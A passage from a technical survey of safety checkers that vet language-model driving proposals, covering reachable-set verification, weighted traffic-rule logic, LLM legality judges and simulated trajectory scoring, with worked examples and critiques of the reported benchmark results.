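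An example with invented numbers shows how a set becomes empty. The ego vehicle is traveling at 10 meters per second on a single-lane road. The rear bumper of the car ahead is 15 meters away and moving at a steady 5 meters per second. The model proposes ACCELERATE, which allows any acceleration from just above 0.2 to 6 meters per second squared. After one second, the front of the ego vehicle can be anywhere from 10.1 to 13 meters along the road, and the other car's bumper is at 20. After two seconds, the ego vehicle's range would be 20.4 to 32 meters, but the bumper is at 25, so the checker removes everything beyond that. After three seconds, even the gentlest permitted acceleration would take the ego vehicle to 30.9 meters, past the bumper at 30, so the set is empty and the checker vetoes the proposal.

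KEEP would narrowly pass a three-second check in this scene, because slowing at 0.2 meters per second squared leaves the ego vehicle at 29.1 meters. It would fail a four-second check, while DECELERATE passes both.

Real reachable sets have four dimensions: position and speed along the road, and position and speed across it. Obstacles give these sets complicated shapes. Manzinger, Pek and Althoff note in *Using Reachable Sets for Trajectory Planning of Automated Vehicles* that computing the exact set is generally intractable. The checker therefore computes an overapproximation, a simpler set that contains the exact one and is ideally only slightly larger.

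One simplification is to treat the car as a point with limits on its speed and acceleration, as Söntges and Althoff did in *Computing the Drivable Area of Autonomous Road Vehicles in Dynamic Road Scenes*. SanDRA relies on *CommonRoad-Reach*, a toolbox by Irani Liu, Würsching and colleagues that offers an algorithm of this kind. For each time step, the algorithm moves the previous set forward according to the limits and divides the area it covers into rectangles. If a rectangle collides with an obstacle, the algorithm halves it and keeps halving the colliding pieces until none collide or the pieces fall below a chosen size. It then works out which speeds are possible in each free rectangle.

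The calculation must also account for the formula. Irani Liu and Althoff (2023), in *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles*, divided the set by the predicates in the formula and then searched for sequences of pieces that satisfy it. Lercher and Althoff do both at once by converting the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that records how much of the formula the car has fulfilled so far. The program can immediately discard any piece outside the lane for FOLLOW-LANE, but for LEFT-LANE it has to keep pieces in both lanes until the last step and then delete those that do not lead to the left lane.

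In the scene used to compare the two methods, the ego vehicle approaches a priority road and has to give way to a crossing car. The older method generated pieces inside the intersection and deleted them later, while the newer one did not generate them at the time step examined. The newer method needed 23 pieces and 12 milliseconds, compared with 163 pieces and 185 milliseconds for the older one.

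Manzinger and colleagues found that their planner, which also searches reachable sets, typically got faster as traffic became more complex, because obstacles leave less free space to process. This is useful in a safety checker, which has the least time to finish when few maneuvers are left to the car.

### What an empty set proves

Lercher and Althoff proved that their computed set contains every drivable trajectory that satisfies the formula, so if the set is empty, no such trajectory exists. A veto from such a checker is therefore a proof that the car cannot carry out the maneuver, as the formula defines it, within the horizon, provided that the predictions and the limits on the car's motion are right.

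A non-empty set proves much less, because it may consist entirely of states that belong to the overapproximation but that no real car could reach safely. The calculation treats the car as a point that can move sideways without steering and accelerate at its full limits along and across the road at once. With SanDRA's limits of 6 meters per second squared along the road and 4 across it, the combined acceleration is 7.2, which may be more than the tires can deliver.

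The check also has to account for the size of the car. In collision tests, Lercher and Althoff replace the ego vehicle with the largest circle that fits inside its outline. For a car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide, the circle leaves out 1.35 meters at each end. The circle would fit into a two-meter gap between two cars in the next lane, which is too short for the car itself. Manzinger and colleagues' planner instead covers the car with three circles, so any path that is clear for the circles is also clear for the car.

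An MPC planner can reject a good lane because it fails to find a path that exists. A reachable-set checker does not miss such paths, but it can approve a maneuver when no path for it exists.

Lercher and Althoff describe computing the reachable set as a preparatory step that "does not replace" motion planning. A planner still has to search within the set for a trajectory and confirm that it complies. Manzinger and colleagues' planner searches the most promising corridor through the reachable set first and, if it finds no trajectory there, tries the next one.

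SanDRA can work this way by passing the reachable sets of the accepted pair to a planner as constraints. It can also execute the accepted pair directly, as Lin and colleagues did in their highway simulations. In those simulations, LEFT-LANE becomes the simulator's "lane left" command whether the model paired it with KEEP, ACCELERATE or DECELERATE. The checker may therefore approve a lane change on the condition that the car brakes, but the simulator then receives a command that does not include braking. The drives that used set-based predictions still had no collisions, but this result comes from testing and does not follow from the mathematics.

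### One expected path or every possible movement

The forbidden states depend on where the other vehicles will be. A most likely prediction gives each vehicle one expected path. Lin and colleagues used this type in the highway simulations, assuming that every car holds its speed. A set-based prediction gives the whole region a vehicle could occupy under stated limits. The regions predicted by CommonRoad's *SPOT* tool account for full acceleration, full braking and any lane change.

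In the invented example, the most likely prediction was that the car ahead would continue at 5 meters per second. SanDRA's set-based prediction allows other vehicles accelerations of up to 12 meters per second squared. If the car ahead brakes that hard, it stops after about one meter, with its bumper at 16 meters. Two seconds from now, ACCELERATE would put the ego vehicle at 20.4 meters or more and KEEP at 19.6 or more, so both fail. DECELERATE still passes, because full braking stops the ego vehicle after 8.3 meters.

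According to Koschi, Pek and colleagues, the advantage of a set-based prediction is that a plan stays safe even when other traffic departs from the most likely prediction. But the predicted region also has to stay small enough to leave room for driving. For example, a car traveling at 20 meters per second might have a top speed of 30 and be able to brake or accelerate at 12 meters per second squared. After 1.6 seconds, it could be anywhere on a stretch of road about 27 meters long, and after three seconds that stretch is about 69 meters long. In dense traffic, regions of that length soon merge and fill the lane.

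This may be why Lin and colleagues looked three seconds ahead with most likely predictions but only 1.6 seconds ahead with set-based ones. The set-based check therefore cannot cover a complete lane change, because even at the permitted 4 meters per second squared, a car needs about 1.9 seconds to move 3.5 meters sideways and stop drifting. Safety beyond the horizon then depends on the fallback, which must end in a state where the car can remain safely, such as a standstill on the shoulder.

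"Every possible movement" usually means every legal movement. CommonRoad's tool assumes that other road users obey physical limits and traffic rules. If a vehicle breaks a rule, the tool drops the corresponding assumption for that vehicle, which enlarges the vehicle's predicted region and leaves the ego vehicle less room. This protects against the offender's next movements, but the first violation may leave too little time to react. Koschi and Althoff (2020) extended the method to road users who may be hidden from view in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, again limiting it to behavior they call acceptable.

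The full design of SanDRA uses set-based predictions to determine which states would risk a collision, and most likely predictions to determine which states would break a traffic rule. Lin and colleagues explain that most likely predictions better capture how vehicles interact. Using them for traffic rules also avoids counting hard braking twice. The rule on following distance already allows for sudden braking by the car in front, so if the checker applied it to a worst-case position, it would assume that the car had braked as hard as possible and was about to do so again.

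Lin and colleagues also tested the two kinds of prediction separately. When the checker used only the most likely predictions, some simulated drives ended in collisions. Their tests on recorded traffic could not expose this weakness because they used the paths the other cars actually took as the most likely predictions, which gave the checker a perfect forecast.

### Adding German traffic rules

A maneuver can avoid every collision and still be illegal. To rule out such maneuvers, SanDRA joins the formula for each proposed pair to the formulas for the traffic rules, again with "and", so the reachable set contains only trajectories that satisfy every formula. Lin and colleagues used three general rules from German traffic law.

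The first is about following distance. German law generally requires a driver to keep far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. As a formula, this is

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{precedes}\rightarrow\text{keeps\_safe\_distance}),$$

which means that whenever another vehicle is ahead, the gap must exceed the safe distance. That distance, with the terms of the printed formula rearranged, is

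$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2\,|a_{\min}|}-\frac{v_{\text{obs}}^2}{2\,|a_{\text{obs,min}}|}+v\,t_d.$$

Here $v$ and $v_{\text{obs}}$ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead, $|a_{\min}|$ and $|a_{\text{obs,min}}|$ are their strongest braking, and $t_d$ is the ego vehicle's reaction time. The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance. The formula subtracts that of the vehicle ahead and adds the distance the ego vehicle covers before it reacts.

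Lin and colleagues assumed that the ego vehicle can brake at 6 meters per second squared, that the vehicle ahead can brake at 12, and that the reaction time is 0.4 seconds. If both vehicles are traveling at 20 meters per second, the safe distance is 33.3 − 16.7 + 8, or about 24.7 meters. The braking rate assumed for the vehicle ahead is greater than the acceleration of gravity, which makes the rule strict. With a rate of 8 instead, the required gap falls to 16.3 meters.

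The formula compares only the two vehicles' stopping points. This is enough when the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the ego vehicle, as Lin and colleagues require. If the vehicle ahead braked more gently, the two could collide while both were still moving, even if their calculated stopping points were far enough apart. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that Rizaldi and Althoff used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that the safe-distance predicate is correct. Such a proof covers the predicate's definition, but not the value an engineer assumes for how hard the vehicle ahead can brake.

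The second rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{brakes\_abruptly}\rightarrow\text{braking\_justification}).$$

Lin and colleagues count braking as justified when the ego vehicle is executing a fail-safe (fallback) action. The third rule, the speed limit, combines four limits, which depend on the lane, the field of view, the type of vehicle and its braking. A program reads the posted limit from the scene and inserts it into the rule.

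The "always" in these rules includes the present moment, so if the ego vehicle is already too close to the car in front, it breaks the distance rule at step 0 and no proposal can pass until the gap has grown. Most of Lin and colleagues' simulated highway drives started this way, so the car often spent the first few steps emergency braking, whatever the language model proposed. People also often follow too closely, and Lin and colleagues left the rules out of the check in their tests on recorded traffic because many drivers in such recordings break them.

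### Three proposals at an intersection

Lin and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on a German city street. The ego vehicle is traveling at 7.7 meters per second and slowing at 2.1 meters per second squared as it approaches an intersection with traffic lights, with another vehicle ahead. It has a lane to its right but none to its left, so the program offers all four speed actions and two lane actions, FOLLOW-LANE and RIGHT-LANE. The user's command is "drive faster". The checker looks ahead 2.5 seconds in 25 steps.

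GPT-4o returns three pairs:

1. ACCELERATE and RIGHT-LANE
2. KEEP and RIGHT-LANE
3. DECELERATE and FOLLOW-LANE

The checker starts with the first pair and the most likely predictions. The reachable set shrinks as the ego vehicle approaches the vehicle ahead. At step 23 the set is very small, and at step 24 the predicted position of that vehicle covers all of it, leaving the set empty. The pair therefore fails a tenth of a second before the end of the horizon, and a checker that looked only 2.3 seconds ahead would have approved it. The second pair also fails because collisions leave its reachable set empty.

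The third pair passes, and a planner then samples trajectories inside the reachable set and finds one that the car can drive. This trajectory shows that the pair is feasible under the most likely predictions. The non-empty set alone could not show this, because it is an overapproximation and may contain no drivable trajectory. The set also stays non-empty when the checker switches to set-based predictions, and Lin and colleagues call the pair provably safe on this basis. However, their claim remains unproven because they present no trajectory for the set-based case.

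When the checker adds the three traffic rules, the set for the third pair becomes empty too. The ego vehicle is going too fast to brake smoothly and still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It can satisfy the distance rule only by braking abruptly, which the second rule forbids. The set was not empty before the checker added the rules because DECELERATE permits braking at up to 6 meters per second squared, which is enough to avoid a collision.

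Irani Liu and Althoff list the early detection of conflicting rules as an advantage of their method, and here the conflict shows up as an empty set before any planner runs. But the empty set does not identify the conflict as the cause, so Lin and colleagues had to supply that explanation themselves. A language model told only that its maneuver was vetoed might propose another way of slowing down in the same lane, which the same two rules would block.

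With no proposal left, SanDRA switches to its fallback and brakes to a stop. Lin and colleagues' definition counts hard braking in the fallback as justified, so the fallback may legally carry out the maneuver that the rules denied to the language model. A human driver would more likely see the short gap itself as the reason to brake. If the second rule allowed hard braking for that reason, the checker could have accepted GPT-4o's third proposal in its harder-braking form, provided the car was not already too close at step 0.

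## Checking a maneuver against written traffic rules

SanDRA's checker gets exact positions, speeds and lanes from a simulator or a recording. A model that drives from camera images has no such data, so checkers for these models have two parts. The first turns the image into predicates, such as "there is a red light", and the second tests the model's maneuver against rules that use those predicates.

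### Weighted rules from a driving handbook

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAuto*, took their rules from the California Driver Handbook. GPT-4o first rewrote each passage as a condition and an action that the driver should or should not take, and then translated the result into logic. It kept obligations and prohibitions and ignored anything that a driver merely may do. The rule for red lights came out as

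$$\text{SolidRedLight}\Rightarrow\neg\text{Accelerate}\wedge\neg\text{LeftPass}\wedge\neg\text{Yield},$$

which means that at a red light the car must not accelerate, pass on the left or yield. (The ban on yielding is odd and may be a translation error.)

The driving model is a fine-tuned version of Video-LLaVA, an open model that accepts video. It receives a short clip and the car's recent speed and steering, and outputs a sentence such as "The car is slowing down to stop." GPT-4o matches the sentence to one or more of 16 actions. The researchers trained an object detector on 23 minutes of footage from San Diego to detect traffic lights and signs.

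To allow for exceptions and uncertainty, SafeAuto gives each rule a weight and combines the rules in a Markov logic network, a method that Richardson and Domingos described in 2006. The network assigns a probability to every "world", meaning every way of making all the predicates true or false:

$$P(X)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{f}w_f\sum_{a_f}\phi_f(a_f)\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the world, $w_f$ is the weight of formula $f$, and $\phi_f$ is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The inner sum runs over everything the formula could refer to. In SafeAuto that is only the current scene, so each formula adds either its weight or nothing. $Z$ makes the probabilities add to 1. Breaking a rule makes a world less probable but not impossible. If nothing else differs, a world that breaks a formula of weight 2 is about one-seventh as likely as one that satisfies it.

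While the car drives, the detector's output and the model's answer set the values of some of the predicates. The network then computes the most probable action given those values. If that action contradicts the model's, SafeAuto overrides the model.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. BDD-X contains driving videos with descriptions of what the car did, and DriveLM contains questions about camera images from city driving. The network for BDD-X weighs 35 formulas against each other, but only ten of them are traffic rules. Sixteen favor whatever the model suggested (if the model chose to accelerate, accelerate), and nine concern the car's recent motion.

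### A red light, worked through

The red-light rule has the highest weight in the BDD-X network, but *SafeAuto* gives no numerical weights, so the ones in this example are invented. The car has been slowing down, the detector reports a red light, and the model proposes to accelerate. We compare three possible actions:

| Formula | Weight | Accelerate | Keep speed | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a red light, do not accelerate, pass on the left or yield | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
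| If the model chose to accelerate, accelerate | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| If the car has been slowing down, decelerate or stop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Probability | | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |

The probabilities are $e^2$, $e^4$ and $e^5$, each divided by the sum of the three. The other formulas' conditions are false in this scene, so these formulas add the same amount to each total and cancel out.

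The network's result is to stop, so SafeAuto adds the sentence "The ego vehicle should stop" to its question and asks the model again. For DriveLM, where the model answers multiple-choice questions, SafeAuto removes the options that conflict with the network's result and has the model choose from the rest.

If training had given the red-light rule a weight of only 0.5, accelerating would have scored higher, 2 to 1.5. Unlike an ordinary veto, a Markov logic network can therefore let a strong preference of the model outweigh a traffic rule.

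A less obvious problem appears if the car has been speeding up, because a different formula then applies, which favors keeping speed or accelerating. If its weight is also 1, the totals are 3 for accelerating, 5 for keeping speed and 4 for stopping, so the network's output would be to drive through the red light at a steady speed. The printed rule forbids accelerating at a red light but not crossing the intersection, so keeping speed scores higher than stopping for any positive weights.

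Other translations are also too lenient. The stop-sign rule for BDD-X accepts slowing down without stopping, and the red-light rule for DriveLM forbids only driving fast. But anyone who reads the formulas can find and correct such errors, which is much harder when a rule exists only inside a neural network.

### What the logic network added

SafeAuto has two other main components. A training method improves the model's numerical predictions, and a retrieval system finds similar past drives and shows them to the model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the logic network with and without retrieval, always using the improved training:

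| Measure | Without the logic network | With it |
|---|---|---|
| BDD-X accuracy, no retrieval | 61.94% | 62.97% |
| BDD-X accuracy, with retrieval | 91.00% | 92.18% |
| DriveLM accuracy, no retrieval | 63.21% | 66.86% |
| DriveLM accuracy, with retrieval | 74.01% | 74.60% |
| BDD-X actions that break a rule, with retrieval | 5.90% | 4.50% |
| DriveLM actions that break a rule, with retrieval | 1.03% | 0.75% |

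Accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's recorded answer, not safety. The gains in the full system are small, at about 25 more correct answers out of 2,123 test cases in BDD-X and four out of 685 in DriveLM.

Improving the model prevented more rule-breaking than adding the checker did. On BDD-X, training and retrieval cut the share of actions that broke a rule from 11.64% to 5.90%, and the logic network then removed another 1.4 percentage points. A strict veto using the same rules and detected signs would have left no violations.

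The predicates were very useful, but mostly for retrieval. Accuracy on BDD-X stayed at about 60% when the system searched for similar drives without them and reached 91% when it searched with them. Using them in the check added about one percentage point.

Checking with an incomplete set of predicates can make the system less accurate. With only the five most common environmental predicates, the full system's accuracy on BDD-X was 87.75%, lower than with no logic network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say predicate extraction needs improvement, especially in scenes where few predicates are available.

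The 20 environmental predicates for BDD-X also leave out other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Twelve describe traffic lights and signs, and eight describe the car's own recent motion. The checker therefore can't flag a decision to accelerate toward a person in the road, although it can flag one to accelerate at a red light.

### Adding other road users and a short memory

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GUARDAD*, set out to fill this gap. Their system, GuardAD, still uses predicates for the ego vehicle's action and for signs and lights. It adds predicates for whether someone is in a particular region, such as a vehicle ahead on the left, and for how that road user is moving. One of its rules is

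$$\text{Front\_Center\_Bicycle\_Approach}\Rightarrow\text{Decelerate}\vee\text{Stop}.$$

Under one rule, the ego vehicle must slow down or stop if a cyclist straight ahead is approaching. When a rule's condition is true, its requirement becomes an active constraint.

A single image can mislead the checker, because a detector may miss a cyclist for one frame or report one who isn't there. GuardAD therefore also looks at the constraints from the previous four steps. A second set of weighted rules links those steps to the present, and the probability of a set of current constraints $\hat Z_t$ is

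$$p(\hat Z_t\mid Z_{t-4},\dots,Z_{t-1})\propto\exp\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k\Big),$$

where $f_k$ counts how many times rule $k$ holds across the window.

Suppose one rule, with an invented weight of 0.8, requires the car to slow down now if a cyclist was approaching at an earlier step. Another, with an invented weight of 1, favors leaving the car unconstrained. If the detector reported the cyclist in three of the four steps, imposing the slow-down constraint satisfies the first rule for all four steps and scores 3.2. Leaving it out satisfies the first rule only for the step without a report, and scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. The checker therefore imposes the constraint despite the missed detection. If the detector reported a cyclist only once, imposing the constraint still scores 3.2 but leaving it out scores 3.4, so the checker treats the report as a false alarm.

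The same caution could delay the response to a real cyclist who has just appeared. The program probably does use the current step's constraints, since the accompanying text describes the calculation as refining them. But the printed formula leaves out the current step, and if taken literally, it would prevent a new hazard from affecting the constraints until the next step.

GuardAD then tests the proposal:

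$$\delta_t=\mathbb{1}\left[a_t\not\models\hat Z_t\right]$$

GuardAD's check returns 1 if the proposed action $a_t$ violates at least one constraint that the network has activated, and 0 otherwise. This is closer to a veto than SafeAuto's method, in which the model's preference adds to the score of the action it proposed and can outweigh a rule. After a violation, GPT-4o puts the constraints into words, for example that only stopping or decelerating is allowed, and the driving model chooses again.

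### Accident rates without accidents

The main test used *VRU-Accident* (Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty, 2025), a collection of 1,000 real dashcam videos of accidents and near-accidents involving pedestrians or cyclists. Each video comes with six multiple-choice questions, including one about what would have prevented the accident. The test is open-loop because the videos are recordings, so the model's answers can't change what happens in them.

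Zhang, Yue and colleagues nevertheless report an accident rate, the share of cases that would end in an accident given the tested model's answers. Two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen-3, judged which cases would. The table gives the rate based on GPT-4o's judgments first and the rate based on Qwen-3's second. All three models in the table are vision-language models for driving, including DriveLM, which shares its name with the dataset.

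| Driving model | No checker | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 64.1% / 81.3% | 56.1% / 61.9% | 35.6% / 32.8% |
| Dolphins | 89.3% / 92.4% | 67.2% / 75.6% | 32.5% / 41.4% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 53.9% / 56.3% | 50.0% / 52.8% | 43.1% / 49.1% |

GuardAD did better than SafeAuto with every driving model and both graders, but the size of the improvement varies a lot. The absolute rates are also unreliable. The two graders differ by 17 percentage points on DriveLM without a checker, even though they graded the same videos. Another problem is that GPT-4o graded answers that its own prompts had helped produce. This cannot fully explain the lower rates, because Qwen-3 also found a large drop for DriveLM and Dolphins.

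A bigger problem is that every video shows an accident or a near-accident, so braking is often a good answer and the accident rate doesn't penalize unnecessary braking. A version of GuardAD that simply forced a cautious action, such as stopping, after each violation had an even lower accident rate, though it did worse on the benchmark's questions.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues also tested the two kinds of rules separately with DriveLM. According to GPT-4o's grades, rules about the ego vehicle and traffic law alone reduced the accident rate from 64.1% to 48.3%. Rules about other road users alone reduced it to 53.5%, and both kinds together reduced it to 35.6%. GuardAD had a lower accident rate than SafeAuto's 56.1% even without rules about other road users, so those rules explain only part of its advantage. The longer window doesn't explain all of it either, because GuardAD still outperformed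 SafeAuto when it looked back only one step.

### Simulated routes and a human driver

For a closed-loop test, the researchers used *Bench2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that several of them had helped build. It connects driving models to the CARLA simulator through a second language model, which turns their commands into steering, throttle and brake. A route counts as a success only if the car completes it without violations, so a route can fail without a crash.

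With GuardAD, DriveLM's success rate rose from 8.46% to 12.32%. The lower figure matches DriveLM's published result on the benchmark's 220 especially dangerous scenarios, so GuardAD was probably tested on those. If so, DriveLM succeeded in eight or nine more scenarios with GuardAD and still failed in about 193.

Changes unrelated to safety checks can produce a similar improvement. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues let DriveLM attach a speed to its commands, its success rate on the 220 standard routes rose from 9.09% to 12.52%. A checker's benefit is hard to see when the model fails about nine routes in ten, and many of those failures may come from translating the maneuver into controls, which happens after the check.

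The final test compared GuardAD with a person. An experienced driver drove through a CARLA scene in a laboratory vehicle simulator and hit a pedestrian who suddenly ran into the lane in seven of 20 trials. The researchers then showed the recorded observations to DriveLM. By their count, it had 13 collisions in 20 trials without GuardAD and eight with it.

Only the human driver's collisions happened in the simulation. For the models, a trial counted as a collision if neither DriveLM nor GuardAD called for a stop in the 2.5 seconds before the marked time of impact. This criterion can misclassify trials. A car traveling at 10 meters per second needs about 1.7 seconds to stop if it brakes at 6 meters per second squared, so a command to stop half a second before impact would come too late but still count as avoiding the collision. A command to decelerate two seconds before impact might prevent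 the collision but would count as a collision. With 20 trials, a difference of one collision between GuardAD and the driver is far too little evidence to show that they perform about equally well.

### Letting a language model judge legality

Formulas work well for a red-light rule but become awkward for rules with many exceptions, and the law differs from place to place. In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-written logic does not scale to these exceptions and local differences. Their system, DriveReg, leaves the rules in ordinary language and has a language model apply them.

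In DriveReg, a vision-language model describes the camera images and writes a search query. A retrieval program then finds the paragraphs in the local regulations closest in meaning to the query and picks out the most relevant sentences. For Boston, the collection includes city rules, state law, the Massachusetts driver's manual and 12 court cases.

GPT-4o receives these sentences along with the scene description and a list of possible actions, such as turning left at the current speed, while accelerating or while decelerating. It separates binding rules from safety advice and labels each action as legal or illegal and as safe or unsafe. DriveReg keeps only the actions labeled both legal and safe. In one Boston scene, it labeled accelerating toward a clear crosswalk as legal but unsafe.

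Cai and colleagues tested how often DriveReg's labels matched human ones on 360 written scenarios and 140 real images from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles. In the hardest written scenarios, GPT-4o judged legality correctly for 86% of actions from its own knowledge and 95% when given the retrieved rules. DriveReg's full reasoning procedure raised this to 99%. On real images, DriveReg's accuracy on legality was 91% to 95%, depending on the city, compared with 84% to 91% for GPT-4o alone.

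Retrieved rules clearly helped here, whereas Lin and colleagues found that adding traffic rules to GPT-4o's prompt barely improved its proposals. But the tasks differ. DriveReg's model judges actions it is given instead of proposing them, and many of its rules concern whether a maneuver is allowed at all. Two of the three rules Lin and colleagues tested impose limits that depend on exact distances and speeds, and such limits are much easier to check with a formula than with a paragraph of text.

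DriveReg's main advantage is its broader coverage. Its scenarios draw on 562 rules, compared with the ten traffic rules in SafeAuto's BDD-X network. Moving to another city means changing the documents instead of writing new formulas. In a Singapore scene, for example, DriveReg correctly rejected a right turn at a red light, which is often legal in the United States. The two turns are not equivalent, though, because traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic. DriveReg also cites the rules behind each decision, so a person can look them up.

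However, the judge can make its own mistakes, like any model critic. GPT-4o may overlook an exception or misapply a rule even when given the right text, whereas engineers can test a fixed formula on every combination of its inputs. At 91% accuracy, about one label in 11 is wrong. This figure counts approving an illegal action the same as rejecting a legal one, although the first error is usually much worse for a checker.

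Neither approach ensures that the system sees the scene correctly. Some of DriveReg's errors came from mistaking solid lane markings for broken ones, and a perfect formula would have failed on the same input. DriveReg is also slow, taking about two seconds per decision with full explanations and one second without. In its Los Angeles road test, a human drove the car while DriveReg ran without any control over it.

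SafeAuto's use of GPT-4o suggests a compromise in which a language model translates the law into formulas once and people check them before any car uses them. This keeps the language model out of the final judgment, but the people checking still have to catch errors such as treating "do not accelerate" as equivalent to "stop".

Fixed formulas also need little enough computation to score large numbers of actions during training. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, encoded parts of the United Kingdom's Highway Code and rewarded a driving model for following them. On about 3,600 test images from CARLA, the share of rule checks that the model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The best version after this training always slowed down as required when it had to give way to pedestrians,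 which the model had never done before. Following distance improved much less, and violations fell only from about one in eight relevant images to one in ten. The rules are used only during training, so this design cannot stop the remaining violations on the road.

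## Checking a trajectory by simulating the next few seconds

Some checkers simulate a proposed trajectory before the car drives it. The checker predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds, moves a simulated car along the trajectory among them, and scores the outcome. It can use these scores to pick the best of several proposals as well as to reject bad ones.

*PlanAgent* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of using simulation to check a language model's driving plans. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, writes the code for a small motion planner. Another module simulates the planner and scores its driving. If the score is too low, GPT-4V tries again.

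Many of these scores follow NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives. *LWDrive* (2026) uses this form:

$$\text{score}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for no collision, $DAC$ for staying in the drivable area, $EP$ for the ego vehicle's progress, $TTC$ for time to collision and $C$ for comfort. Colliding or leaving the drivable area reduces the whole score to zero, but good progress can make up for a poor time to collision.

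The score also depends on how the program predicts traffic. PDM-Closed, a strong planner without a language model that *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) describes, assumes that every other road user keeps its current velocity. If none of its candidate trajectories is free of infractions, it brakes and stays where it is. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates several possible futures and averages the scores. This avoids relying on a single forecast, but a trajectory that crashes in one future can still have the highest average. With five futures, a trajectory that scores 0 in one because of a collision and 1 in the others averages 0.8, which beats a cautious trajectory that scores 0.7 in all five. CoPlanner reduces this risk by first discarding trajectories whose opening stretch scores zero.

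### The scoring rule in AutoAgent0

In *AutoAgent0* (2026), published in October, an ordinary neural network does the driving. A language model chooses a maneuver only after the checker has rejected everything the network proposed. The network, SparseDriveV2 in most of the tests, proposes trajectories of eight positions that cover four seconds. A fixed program then scores each trajectory:

$$\text{score}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot VRU\cdot\frac{5\,TTC+5\,EP+2\,LK}{12}$$

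| Term | How the program sets it |
|---|---|
| $NC$ (no collision) | 0 if the ego vehicle would hit a vehicle or object within 1.5 seconds or a pedestrian within 3 seconds, otherwise 1. Both periods grow to the car's stopping time plus half a second if that is longer |
| $DAC$ (drivable area) | 1 if the trajectory ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder, 0 elsewhere |
| $VRU$ (vulnerable road users) | 0 if $TTC$ fails because of a pedestrian, otherwise 1 |
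| $TTC$ (time to collision) | 0 if looking another 0.2 to 1 second ahead along the trajectory reveals an overlap with another road user, otherwise 1 |
| $EP$ (progress) | Distance along the route, divided by the distance covered at 5 meters per second, up to 1 |
| $LK$ (lane keeping) | 0 if the trajectory ends more than 1.5 meters from the center of the nearest lane, otherwise 1 |

A zero in any of the first three terms rejects the trajectory, regardless of the other terms. To pass, a trajectory must score at least 0.43. This threshold follows from the weights, since a trajectory that scores zero on two of the last three terms gets at most 5/12, or 0.417, and fails.

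A trajectory that scores zero on only one of these terms can pass, even if that term is time to collision. For example, a trajectory that stays in its lane but comes too close to another car has a progress term of 0.8 if it averages 4 meters per second. Its score is (0 + 4 + 2)/12, or 0.5, so it passes. At 2 meters per second, the score is 0.33 and the checker rejects it. The checker can therefore accept the faster of two trajectories that both come too close. The designers added the $VRU$ gate to prevent this trade-off with pedestrians, but kept the trade-off for vehicles.

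The rules have other gaps. With SparseDriveV2, the program checks the drivable area and the lane only at the end of the trajectory, so a path that cuts across a sidewalk and returns to the lane can pass both checks. The forecast keeps each car's current steering and acceleration constant and leaves a standing pedestrian in place, even one about to step off the curb.

### Fifteen recovery maneuvers

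If no trajectory passes, AutoAgent0 calls Anthropic's Opus 5 model and gives it front-camera images, the route instruction, a description of the scene, the reasons for the rejection and a list of available maneuvers. The full library has fifteen maneuvers, including braking, waiting, creeping forward, reversing, swerving, changing lanes, borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle, and a three-point turn.

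Opus 5 names up to five maneuvers and gives each a probability. A program then tries different speeds and sideways distances for each maneuver, with more combinations for the more likely ones, and turns each combination into a trajectory. The same checker scores these trajectories, and the car drives the best one that passes. If none passes, the program adds the reasons for the failure to the next prompt and removes the rejected kind of maneuver from the list. After three unsuccessful calls to Opus 5, the car brakes, and this fallback does not have to pass the check.

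In one test scene, a vehicle blocked the road. Opus 5 first tried to pass it on the right and failed. It then reversed to make room, tried the right side again and completed the route without a collision. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, alternated between creeping forward and swerving left in the same scene. It had misjudged both the vehicle's motion and the side with room to pass, and the drive ended with a collision and a timeout.

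### Results on two benchmarks

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. One route in each pair is ordinary, and the other adds an unusual hazard, such as animals crossing or a wall painted to look like a road. A route counts as successful if the car finishes it without a collision, a traffic violation or a long blockage.

*AutoAgent0* reports that the success rate with SparseDriveV2 rose from 63.4% to 83.4%. The rate rose from 32.0% to 69.0% with UniAD, a weaker driving network, and from 85.0% to 90.3% with BridgeDrive, the strongest of the three. Most of the newly successful routes had previously ended in collisions.

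NavSafe-∞ has 280 safety-critical scenarios in a photorealistic simulator. The success rate with SparseDriveV2 rose from 48.8% to 63.6%, and two weaker networks gained more than 30 percentage points each. However, the ride became rougher, and the share of driving segments within the comfort limits fell from 93.4% to 76.0% with SparseDriveV2.

The checker accounts for only part of these gains. SparseDriveV2 and UniAD drive from cameras alone, but AutoAgent0 adds laser and radar sensors and a separate object detector. For Fail2Drive, the researchers also trained two detection modules on pedestrians and static obstacles in CARLA, but did not measure how much these modules contributed. BridgeDrive already used a laser sensor, which may be one reason it gained the least, although it also had the least room to improve.

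### Vetoes alone prevent collisions but not failures

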